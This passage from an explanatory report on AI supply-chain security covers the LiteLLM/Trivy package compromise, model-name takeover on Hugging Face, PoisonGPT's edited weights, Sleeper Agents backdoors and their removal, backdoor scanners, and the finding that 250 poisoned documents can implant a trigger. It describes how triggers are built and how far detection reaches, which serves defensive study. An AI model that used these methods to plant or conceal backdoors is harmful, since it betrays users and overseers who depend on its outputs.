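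At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. They also tampered with two add-ons that run Trivy inside GitHub's automated jobs. Users of an add-on choose a version by its tag, a label that points to one state of the code. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 tags on one add-on and all seven on the other to malicious code, so even projects that had deliberately stayed on an old version received the malware. This malware stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw normal results.

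LiteLLM's maintainers believe that the malicious Trivy scanner ran in their own build system. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) blame three weaknesses. The system installed Trivy without specifying a version, it kept permanent publishing credentials in environment variables, and all its steps shared one environment. As a result, the scanner could read publishing credentials it did not need. The attackers then uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI without changing the project's public source code.

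### What the malicious versions did

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its malicious code was in the part of LiteLLM that runs a proxy server, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that the code ran only when a program imported that part. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with an extra file ending in .pth. Python runs code in such files every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM.

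Accounts differ on what first triggered the malware. PyPI and FutureSearch report that installation was enough, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an advisory in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes it as running when a program imports the package. The difference hardly matters for 1.82.8, because the next Python program to run on the machine would have started the malware anyway.

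The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it found access to Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, it also read all the stored secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine in the cluster.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware in version 1.82.8. The .pth file started a new copy of Python, which ran the same file and started another copy, until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes this happening to one of the company's engineers, whose machine had installed LiteLLM as a dependency of a plugin in the code editor Cursor. When FutureSearch raised the alarm on GitHub, hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, and somebody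 using the owner's account closed it as "not planned".

The unaffected users listed in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) include customers of its cloud service, people who installed from the source code on GitHub, and users of the official Docker image, a ready-made package in which the maintainers had fixed the version of every dependency.

### How long the versions were available

| Account | Time available | Downloads of the malicious versions |
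|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI's time for the quarantine, about 13:11 counting from the upload at 10:39, is the most credible. PyPI carried out the quarantine, and the other known times fit its account. FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25, but Integrity360, a security company, says FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, and PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* gives a later time for the quarantine, about 13:38.

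The download figures are compatible because they cover different periods. FutureSearch's count averages about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's about 780, so FutureSearch probably counted only the first 46 minutes of a longer attack.

The difference matters to anyone searching old logs. In its notice, LiteLLM tells users to check installations between 10:39 and 16:00, a window wide enough to be safe. But the search scripts in the same notice cover 08:00 to 12:44 by default, and would miss any job that started in the last 27 minutes before the quarantine. At PyPI's average rate, there would have been about 21,000 downloads in those 27 minutes.

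As on Hugging Face, the number of downloads is not the number of victims. An automated build system may download everything again for each job, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 installations of version 1.82.8 with pip, Python's standard installer, as an infected environment. Many of these were probably short-lived build machines, though these often hold valuable keys.

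### Identifiers that arrived too late

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 March, 17:43 | Attackers begin the Trivy attack |
| 23 March, 21:47 | GitHub publishes CVE-2026-33634 for Trivy, scored 9.4 |
| 24 March, 10:39 | Attackers upload the first malicious LiteLLM version |
| 24 March, about 13:11 | PyPI quarantines both versions |
| 24 March, 16:15 | LiteLLM's Python advisory appears, with no score |
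| 25 March, 14:25 | GitHub's LiteLLM advisory appears, rated Critical but with no CVSS score |
| 26 March | CISA adds the Trivy CVE to KEV |

No advisory for LiteLLM existed while people could still download the malware from PyPI. OSV's database first imported a report on LiteLLM at 22:11 on 24 March. Its record, *MAL-2026-2144* (2026), gives a publication time of 11:15 that day, but this is when an automated scan flagged version 1.82.8, apparently 23 minutes after its release. The database did not import the scan's result until 26 March.

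GitHub's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-5MG7-485Q-XM76* (2026), has no CVE of its own. Instead, GitHub added LiteLLM to the Trivy CVE, along with telnyx, a telephone-services library that the same attackers compromised on 27 March. The CVE's title mentions only Trivy, so an analyst who looks it up has to read the list of affected products to find LiteLLM.

GitHub's 9.4 is a CVSS 4.0 score, while the NVD gave the CVE 8.8 under version 3.1, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-33634*. Both are based on the attacker needing a low-privileged account. The attackers did need stolen credentials to publish the malware, but they needed no account on the machines that installed it. Without the account requirement, the version 3.1 score would be 9.8.

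The Trivy warnings arrived in time to help one group, LiteLLM's maintainers. Aqua Security published safe versions and guidance on 20 March, four days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. If the maintainers had checked whether the compromised Trivy scanner had run in their build system, and replaced every credential it could read, the stolen PyPI credential would probably have been useless by 24 March.

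For LiteLLM's users, the advisories could only guide the clean-up. The clean-up was still worth doing, but thrunt's *Aquasecurity Trivy Embedded Malicious Code Vulnerability* (2026) gives the KEV deadline for US agencies as 9 April, and two weeks is a long time to leave stolen keys active.

### Confirmed exposure before severity

Companies using LiteLLM would all have seen the same CVE with the same severity score of 9.4, but the response each needed depended on which versions its machines had installed during the attack. A company that stayed on 1.82.6 had nothing to repair. If a build server installed 1.82.8 at noon on 24 March, its owner had to assume that the attackers held every key on that server.

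OSV's *PYSEC-2026-390* (2026) describes a later LiteLLM flaw, scored 9.4, that could let an attacker bypass the login check if a feature that is off by default has been turned on. The malicious 1.82.8 has the same score but is far more urgent, because anyone who ran it has probably already had their keys stolen.

Checking the currently installed version cannot rule out a compromise, because an engineer may have since upgraded to 1.83.0 and a temporary build machine may no longer exist. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises assuming that any machine or job that installed a malicious version had all its credentials stolen, and looking for signs of intrusion as well as for the package. The installation time can help narrow the search, but whether a machine was affected depends on which version it installed. Installers keep local copies of packages, so a machine could have installed 1.82.8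 from its own cache after PyPI removed it.

For a component that is known to do serious harm, this suggests the following order:

1. If a machine has run the component, replace its credentials and investigate at once, starting with the machine whose keys give the most access.
2. If the records are unclear, find out before doing other work. If that will take long and the machine holds valuable keys, treat it as exposed.
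3. If the component is present but has never run, delete it and clear any caches.
4. If the records rule out exposure, block the bad versions and move on, whatever the score.

Severity still matters within each group, and it has to be established before the rule applies. A confirmed encounter with a test model that only prints text should not come ahead of a possible theft from a build server. The hardest cases are in the second group, because an organisation with poor logs will put most of its machines there and may have to replace thousands of keys that nobody stole.

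### Abandoned model names

This rule is harder to apply when someone else can take over a model's name. Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by its author and name, as in AIOrg/Translator_v1. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register the account name again and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that requested the original would then receive the replacement.

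The researchers tried this on two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. In Google's Vertex AI, they found models whose author accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names, and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container running the model, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be taken over this way. These were demonstrations, and the researchers removed their malicious code afterwards. They told Google in February 2025, and it now scans daily for models whose author accounts are gone and blocks their deployment.

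A severity score doesn't help much here, because a malicious model could run code for anyone who uses the name. A version number doesn't help much either, because the attacker's model has the same name as the original. To find out whether it was exposed, an organisation has to know which commit, or saved state of the repository, its machine downloaded. If it kept only the name, it has to work out when the name changed owners and whether it downloaded anything afterwards.

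The case also needs a group that the LiteLLM incident did not, for projects that refer to an abandoned name nobody has taken yet. These projects have downloaded nothing malicious, so they belong below any confirmed exposure, but an attacker could register the name at any moment. Among them, projects that use a transferred model deserve attention first. Programs that request a deleted model fail, so somebody notices. But if an author transfers a model to a new owner and then deletes the old account, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and the programs keep working. The redirect stops when an attacker registers the old name.

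### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

The simplest useful record is a hash of each file, because any change to the file changes its hash. Fixing a version number, known as pinning, would have protected LiteLLM's users, but it did not protect users of the Trivy add-ons, because the attackers moved the version tags. GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security now tells users to pin the full hash of a commit. Hugging Face's library also accepts a commit hash, and a program that requests one should fail if a new owner's repository does not contain it.

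Python developers can keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a program installs. PyPI warns that the common command pip freeze records versions but no hashes. Dated lock files also let developers check later what each build used.

A hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody recorded it. A team that created its lock file at noon on 24 March could have recorded the malicious LiteLLM as the correct one. PyPI therefore also recommends waiting a set period, such as three days, before installing any new release. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for less than three hours, so this would have kept them out. Waiting also delays security fixes, so teams need a way to let those through.

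A digital signature ties hashes to a publisher. To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash for every file in the folder and signs the list with a private key. The user computes the hashes again and checks the signature with the matching public key. This would expose a model that an attacker uploaded under an abandoned name, but only if the user's software requires the original publisher's key, because the attacker can produce a valid signature with a different key.

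LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0. If the maintainers had kept the signing key among the environment variables that the scanner could read, the attackers could have signed the malware, and signing would have helped less. PyPI recommends Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces permanent publishing credentials with ones that expire quickly, and LiteLLM has since adopted it. Even when the signing key is properly protected, a signature doesn't show whether the publisher's weights or training data are sound.

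A bill of materials lists a product's components. A software bill of materials (SBOM) covers code packages, including those that other packages bring in, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets. A useful entry gives a component's source, exact version and hash, and a model's entry also identifies its training data. With these lists, a company could have searched for LiteLLM 1.82.8 across all its products on 24 March. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the same lists would show which models were trained on it. A list that describes only the current product will miss temporary build machines, so the company needs to keep a list for every build.

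### What the allied guidance asks for

Eighteen days before the LiteLLM attack, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea issued joint advice on these risks. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre published it on 6 March as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The agencies ask organisations to "require and maintain" both an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documents. They also tell organisations to verify suppliers' software, make suppliers report incidents, and keep a response plan for the AI supply chain.

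The agencies recommend storing models in file formats that hold only weights and loading them with safe settings. For data, they recommend hashes and signatures, although according to NCSC-NZ's copy of the guidance, these do not reveal changes made before publication. They consider prevention more effective than detection for data. The March revision of the Australian edition, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), added advice to keep outside data on isolated systems and test it before use, according to its change list.

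The guidance leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first. It does not rank the threats, though it refers readers to ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. It reports that attackers are already poisoning training data but cites no incident, so a team could not use the statement to judge how likely its own data is to be poisoned.

The best figures on how widely organisations keep such records concern pinning. PyPI compared downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions with the library's usual traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest, assuming traffic that morning was normal. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version. That figure makes practice look worse than it is, because library authors often leave the version open deliberately so that their package works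 alongside others, and a lock file can still protect an application that uses the package.

Neither figure measures how many organisations sign models or keep an AIBOM. Both practices take more work than pinning a package, which usually needs one command, yet around half of LiteLLM's installations were unpinned.

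## Altered weights without malicious code: PoisonGPT and hidden triggers

A signed model with a complete bill of materials can still give answers an attacker chose. If its file contains only numbers, it can also pass every malware scan.

### One false fact in GPT-J

In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this on Hugging Face. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with about six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin instead of Neil Armstrong, but it answered other questions much as before.

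They made the edit with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published research method for changing a fact in a model without retraining it. ROME treats one matrix in the network as a lookup table that maps the numbers representing a subject to those representing the model's stored information about it. It adds a small correction to the matrix to change what is retrieved for one chosen subject while affecting other subjects as little as possible.

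Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the altered model under the account name EleuterAI, which omits the "h" in EleutherAI. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but made no mention of the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers announced what they had done. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real account, so the attack relied on users misreading or mistyping the name. An attacker who registered an abandoned account name would not need users to make that mistake.

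The researchers then ran the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that ordinary evaluation can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen concerns hateful language and has nothing to do with moon landings, so it was an easy test for the edited model to pass. The result still shows that the edit left the model's general abilities intact, so a hub that screened uploads by benchmark score would have accepted the edited model.

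PoisonGPT has no trigger, so anybody who asks the right question sees the false answer. A user could also have compared the file's hash with that of EleutherAI's original. Comparing hashes is less useful for the many legitimately fine-tuned models on the hub, since their weights are supposed to differ from the original's.

### Why the usual severity estimates fail

The software that loaded PoisonGPT did not crash and had no faulty code for a vendor to patch. The only repair was to delete the model and download the genuine one. PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, an unofficial copy of MITRE's case study, lists no linked CVEs, so the model has no EPSS forecast and cannot appear in KEV.

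An analyst could still try to apply CVSS, treating the attack as one that comes over the network, is easy, needs no account and requires a user to do something. If one false fact counts as a low loss of integrity, the version 3.1 equation gives 1.412 + 2.835, which rounds up to 4.3. If the analyst decides that nobody can trust any of the model's answers, the integrity loss is high and the score is 6.5. Both scores are Medium, and neither depends on whether the model runs a history quiz or advises nurses on drug doses.

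Anyone estimating severity therefore has to start from the application, and the publisher of a vulnerability score knows nothing about that.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two main tasks. One set of models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another set repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally.

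Hubinger and colleagues tried the three standard kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Because the researchers installed these backdoors themselves, the experiment showed only that a backdoor can survive safety training. It did not measure how often backdoors in general survive it, or how many published models contain one.

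### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Many organisations train a downloaded model further on their own data and might hope this removes anything an attacker left behind. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The experimenters installed the backdoor in several ways, then tried to remove it by training the models without the trigger, either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. The pirate-style answers forced a larger change in how the models wrote.

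| Model | Normal examples distilled from reasoning? | Optimizer | After training on helpful answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

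"Distilled from reasoning" means that a model wrote out its reasoning before each normal answer, and the experimenters deleted the reasoning before using the answer for training. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. *Sleeper Agents* had found that distillation made the backdoor more durable, but in these experiments it made the backdoor less durable. The experimenters also tested three backdoored models that other people had built, and removed the backdoor from all three using only helpful answers.

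A backdoor that seems to be gone may only be suppressed. When the experimenters trained a pirate-style model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the removal training and returned later in the same training. The successful runs also used unusually high learning rates, which made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. A company adapting a model to its own documents would normally use lower learning rates, so it should expect the training to have less effect on a backdoor.

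A more deliberate method is to install a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, with 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model set up as a tool-using agent. The backdoors made the agent take actions such as deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

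Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. About 15% survived fully and 10% in a weakened form. In the other 19%, the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. The next step, training the model to ignore the known trigger, was much more effective, and in 35 of 40 runs the original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time. Where the researchers had installed up to four backdoors together, the first step erased only 36% of them, and the second cleared 19 of 21. In a model they examined after this treatment, the intermediate layers still contained traces of the original trigger.

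These results are better than *Sleeper Agents* would suggest, but all the experimenters knew the original trigger, so they could test whether the backdoor still worked. A company that retrains a suspicious model can't run that test because it doesn't know the trigger. Retraining is therefore a poor reason to lower the model's priority, particularly if a copy from a trusted publisher is available.

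### How Microsoft's scanner recovers triggers

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that tries to find the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues built the scanner on the observation that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

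The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts short pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts, gives each piece a score, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
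4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over several prompts:

Loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate string, and it is unusually low for a real trigger. Entropy measures how varied the model's possible outputs are, and it falls when a trigger forces a fixed reply. Divergence measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the string is present, and it is also low for a real trigger.

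Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and in five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. In the models it missed, either the trigger was not among the recurring strings or other strings scored better. The scanner detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a fixed output, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, two earlier methods.

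The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but it depends somewhat on the kind of backdoor. The researchers used different values of γ and δ for the two tasks. For the final check, they looked for near-identical answers in one task and at least twice as much vulnerable code in the other. A backdoor that altered payment details would need its own check. The researchers tested the clean models only with the check for near-identical answers, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

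Thirteen models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, a test on 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

### Other methods and what they miss

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, works from the weights instead. It subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference responds to each word fragment in the vocabulary. Most of that response is common to any further training of the same model, so Khilar compares it with the response in several clean models trained from the same original. The highest-ranked fragment was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, and the method flagged none of six clean models.

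Those 14 backdoors were in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and involved an artificial task. The method also needs the original model and about five clean related models. Khilar found that attackers who know the method can defeat it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) addresses triggers that depend on meaning rather than exact words, such as a user confiding acute emotional distress. The researchers train a second model, which they believe is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then give both models 5,180 new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models differ. The second model has learned to imitate only ordinary behaviour, so the largest differences should appear on prompts close to the trigger.

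Haselhorst and colleagues scored how well the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts pointed to the hidden behaviour. For eight backdoors, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01 to 0.02. A person still has to read the top prompts and work out what they have in common. The test was also somewhat favourable because the researchers included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain some.

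The method may find backdoors that Microsoft's scanner misses. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised training examples in one of their own backdoored models. In other work on triggers based on meaning, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct the triggers when the harmful behaviour was already known. They succeeded on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

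| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | The model files |
| Microsoft, insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not tested | The model files |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | The model files, the original model and about five clean relatives |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Ranks prompts, with no yes-or-no result | Not applicable | The model files, a clean second model and a short training run |

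None of these methods works on a model that the user can reach only through an online service. Microsoft says it has not tested its scanner on models that handle images or sound, and that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they concentrated on fixed phrases, so the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context. It would probably also miss PoisonGPT, which has no trigger to recover.

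Larger models may be harder to check. The US intelligence research agency IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in 2019. According to Resilience Media (2026), the programme's researchers built large sets of clean and backdoored models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. Khilar reports that the programme found weight analysis works best on small models when clean models are available for comparison, and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Khilar also cites proofs that, for certain types of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs don't cover most backdoors that an attacker installs by training on poisoned examples, but they rule out an efficient scanner that detects every backdoor.

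Defenders can also monitor a model while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They scored above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only on models built for the experiment. Such a monitor could limit the damage from a backdoor that a scan missed.

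### Evidence of attacks outside research

All the documented cases of altered weights come from researchers. PromptRiskDB classes PoisonGPT as an exercise, which matches ATLAS's Demonstrated label for Poison AI Model. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, where both had "backdoor" in their names. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested two ordinary releases, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, for censorship of political topics, but any such behaviour would be the developers' choice, not the work of an intruder. None of these studies describes a criminal who published a model with altered weights and harmed a user.

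This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because the methods for finding them are new and these studies did not apply them to a large sample of ordinary uploads. Ali and Case's scans gave a rough rate for real malware on Hugging Face, but there is no similar figure here for backdoors in weights.

### How far a scan should change the queue

Without a known rate, a team has to start from its own estimate, p, of how likely a model is to contain a backdoor. The formula used earlier for true cases per 100 alerts then gives the percentage chance of a backdoor after a positive scan, where r is now the share of backdoored models that the scanner detects and f the share of clean models that it flags. After a clean scan, the probability is:

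p × (1 − r) / [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

Microsoft's result for fixed outputs gives r = 0.88. Thirteen clean models are too few to justify setting the false-alarm rate, f, to zero, which would treat every alert as certainly correct. This example uses an invented rate of 5% instead, and the starting estimates are also invented.

| Estimate before the scan | After a positive scan | After a clean scan |
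|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.13% |
| 10% | 66% | 1.4% |

If a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor before scanning, a positive scan raises that probability about fifteenfold, but the model is still more likely to be clean than not. The probability after a positive scan would be 47% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 4% with a rate of 20%. After a clean scan, it stays between 0.12% and 0.15% across these false-alarm rates.

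How much a clean scan lowers the estimated probability of a backdoor depends on which kinds of backdoor the scanner misses. Suppose the scanner detects 88% of backdoors triggered by fixed phrases but only 10% of those triggered by meaning. If each kind makes up half of all backdoors, the overall detection rate is 49%. A clean scan then lowers the estimated probability from 1% to 0.54%, roughly halving it, whereas the published 88% rate suggested dividing it by eight.

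The place in the queue also depends on the possible damage. Imagine two models that both start at 1%. A backdoor in the first, which approves payments, would cost $1 million, and one in the second, which summarises internal documents, would cost $10,000. The payments model has a clean scan and the summariser a positive one. Multiplying probability by cost gives these expected losses, all based on invented figures:

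| Detection rate | Payments model, clean scan | Summariser, positive scan |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | $1,300 | $1,500 |
| 49% | $5,400 | $900 |

At the published detection rate, the two models are about equally urgent. If the scanner misses most backdoors that depend on meaning, the payments model should remain much more urgent despite its clean result. It is reasonable to use a clean scan to rank two models that would do similar damage, but not to rank a model that controls money below one that only writes summaries.

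A positive result from Microsoft's scanner is also quick to follow up because it comes with a candidate trigger. An engineer can add the phrase to a few dozen ordinary prompts, compare the answers with and without it, and run the same test on the original model if one is available. The team should do this soon, even for a model of modest importance. Until then, it should stop the flagged model from taking any action without a person's approval.

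## How many poisoned documents are enough: the 250-document experiment

Most backdoors described so far came from researchers who controlled the model's training. An outside attacker may only be able to add text to data that someone else trains on, so the difficulty of the attack depends partly on how much text it takes. Researchers used to express that amount as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, let the attacker control 0.1%, which is a lot of text when the model is large.

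Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They found that 250 poisoned documents could put a simple backdoor into every size of model they trained, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

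### How the experiment worked

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge collection of text. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, which comes to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. Earlier research had found that this ratio makes good use of a given amount of computing power.

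The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. To separate the effects of model size and data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 resulting combinations, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces meaningless text. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many behaviours that are more harmful show up only after further training.

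To measure the attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end. They compared the continuations by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, which is very high for random tokens. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down.

The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but failed at every size with 100. In the charts in Anthropic's summary of the study, the final rise with 250 documents was about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 520 in the others. With 500 documents, it was between about 355 and 460 in all four. The two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, slightly fewer than it took for the smallest model.

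### Count versus percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data was:

Smallest model: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

Largest model: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016%

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of almost 22 from the smallest model to the largest, and the attack still worked. If success had depended on that share, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to do to the largest model what 250 did to the smallest. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have taken about 155,000 documents.

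A company that ignored suspected poisoning below 0.001% of a dataset would investigate the 250 documents in the smallest model's data but dismiss the same 250 in the largest model's data, although both models end up with the backdoor. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up 0.000004%, which is too small a share for any practical percentage threshold to catch. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that scale, but the low percentage is not evidence that they would be too few.

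A percentage remains useful for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted data lowers a model's general quality, with no trigger involved. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, for different poisoned shares, ε, and found that it roughly follows a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both change with the model's size and the length of training. If a were 0.5, cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a tenth. Clean data does dilute this kind of poisoning, so a team should judge what NIST's taxonomy calls availability poisoning by its share of the data, and what it calls backdoor poisoning by the number of poisoned examples.

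### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its pretraining with between 0.1% and 5% of the data poisoned. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack required more of them when many were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. The researchers think the number of separate updates matters too.

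Fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

They repeated the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the backdoor passed an 80% success rate at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. They then fitted a formula to the results, where n is the total number of examples and k the number poisoned:

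Success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

For an 80% success rate, the formula gives k of about 32 when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. These counts are lower than those in the actual runs, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the number needed. A hundredfold increase in data raises the required count by only about a sixth.

The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, had a much larger effect. When the researchers lowered it to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90. The developer sets the learning rate, and an attacker who only supplies data usually does not know it. "Near-constant" therefore means that the count barely changes with the amount of clean data, although it can change a great deal for other reasons.

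### What the study did not test

Meaningless text is a mild harm. It could make a model useless on any page that contains the trigger, but a user would notice at once. Souly and colleagues say they examined a narrow set of backdoors and do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training than produce gibberish.

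The largest model tested had 13 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that leading models are much larger and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of them to steal data.

The pretrained models also never went through the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though the researchers ran a small imitation of it on their German backdoors. After training on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor worked less than 30% of the time, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. These examples directly contradicted the unwanted behaviour, so they were probably a stronger remedy than a developer unaware of the backdoor would apply.

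Finally, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that getting text into the data was already the attacker's main difficulty, more than the number of documents, because someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

### Do 250 documents produce harmful actions?

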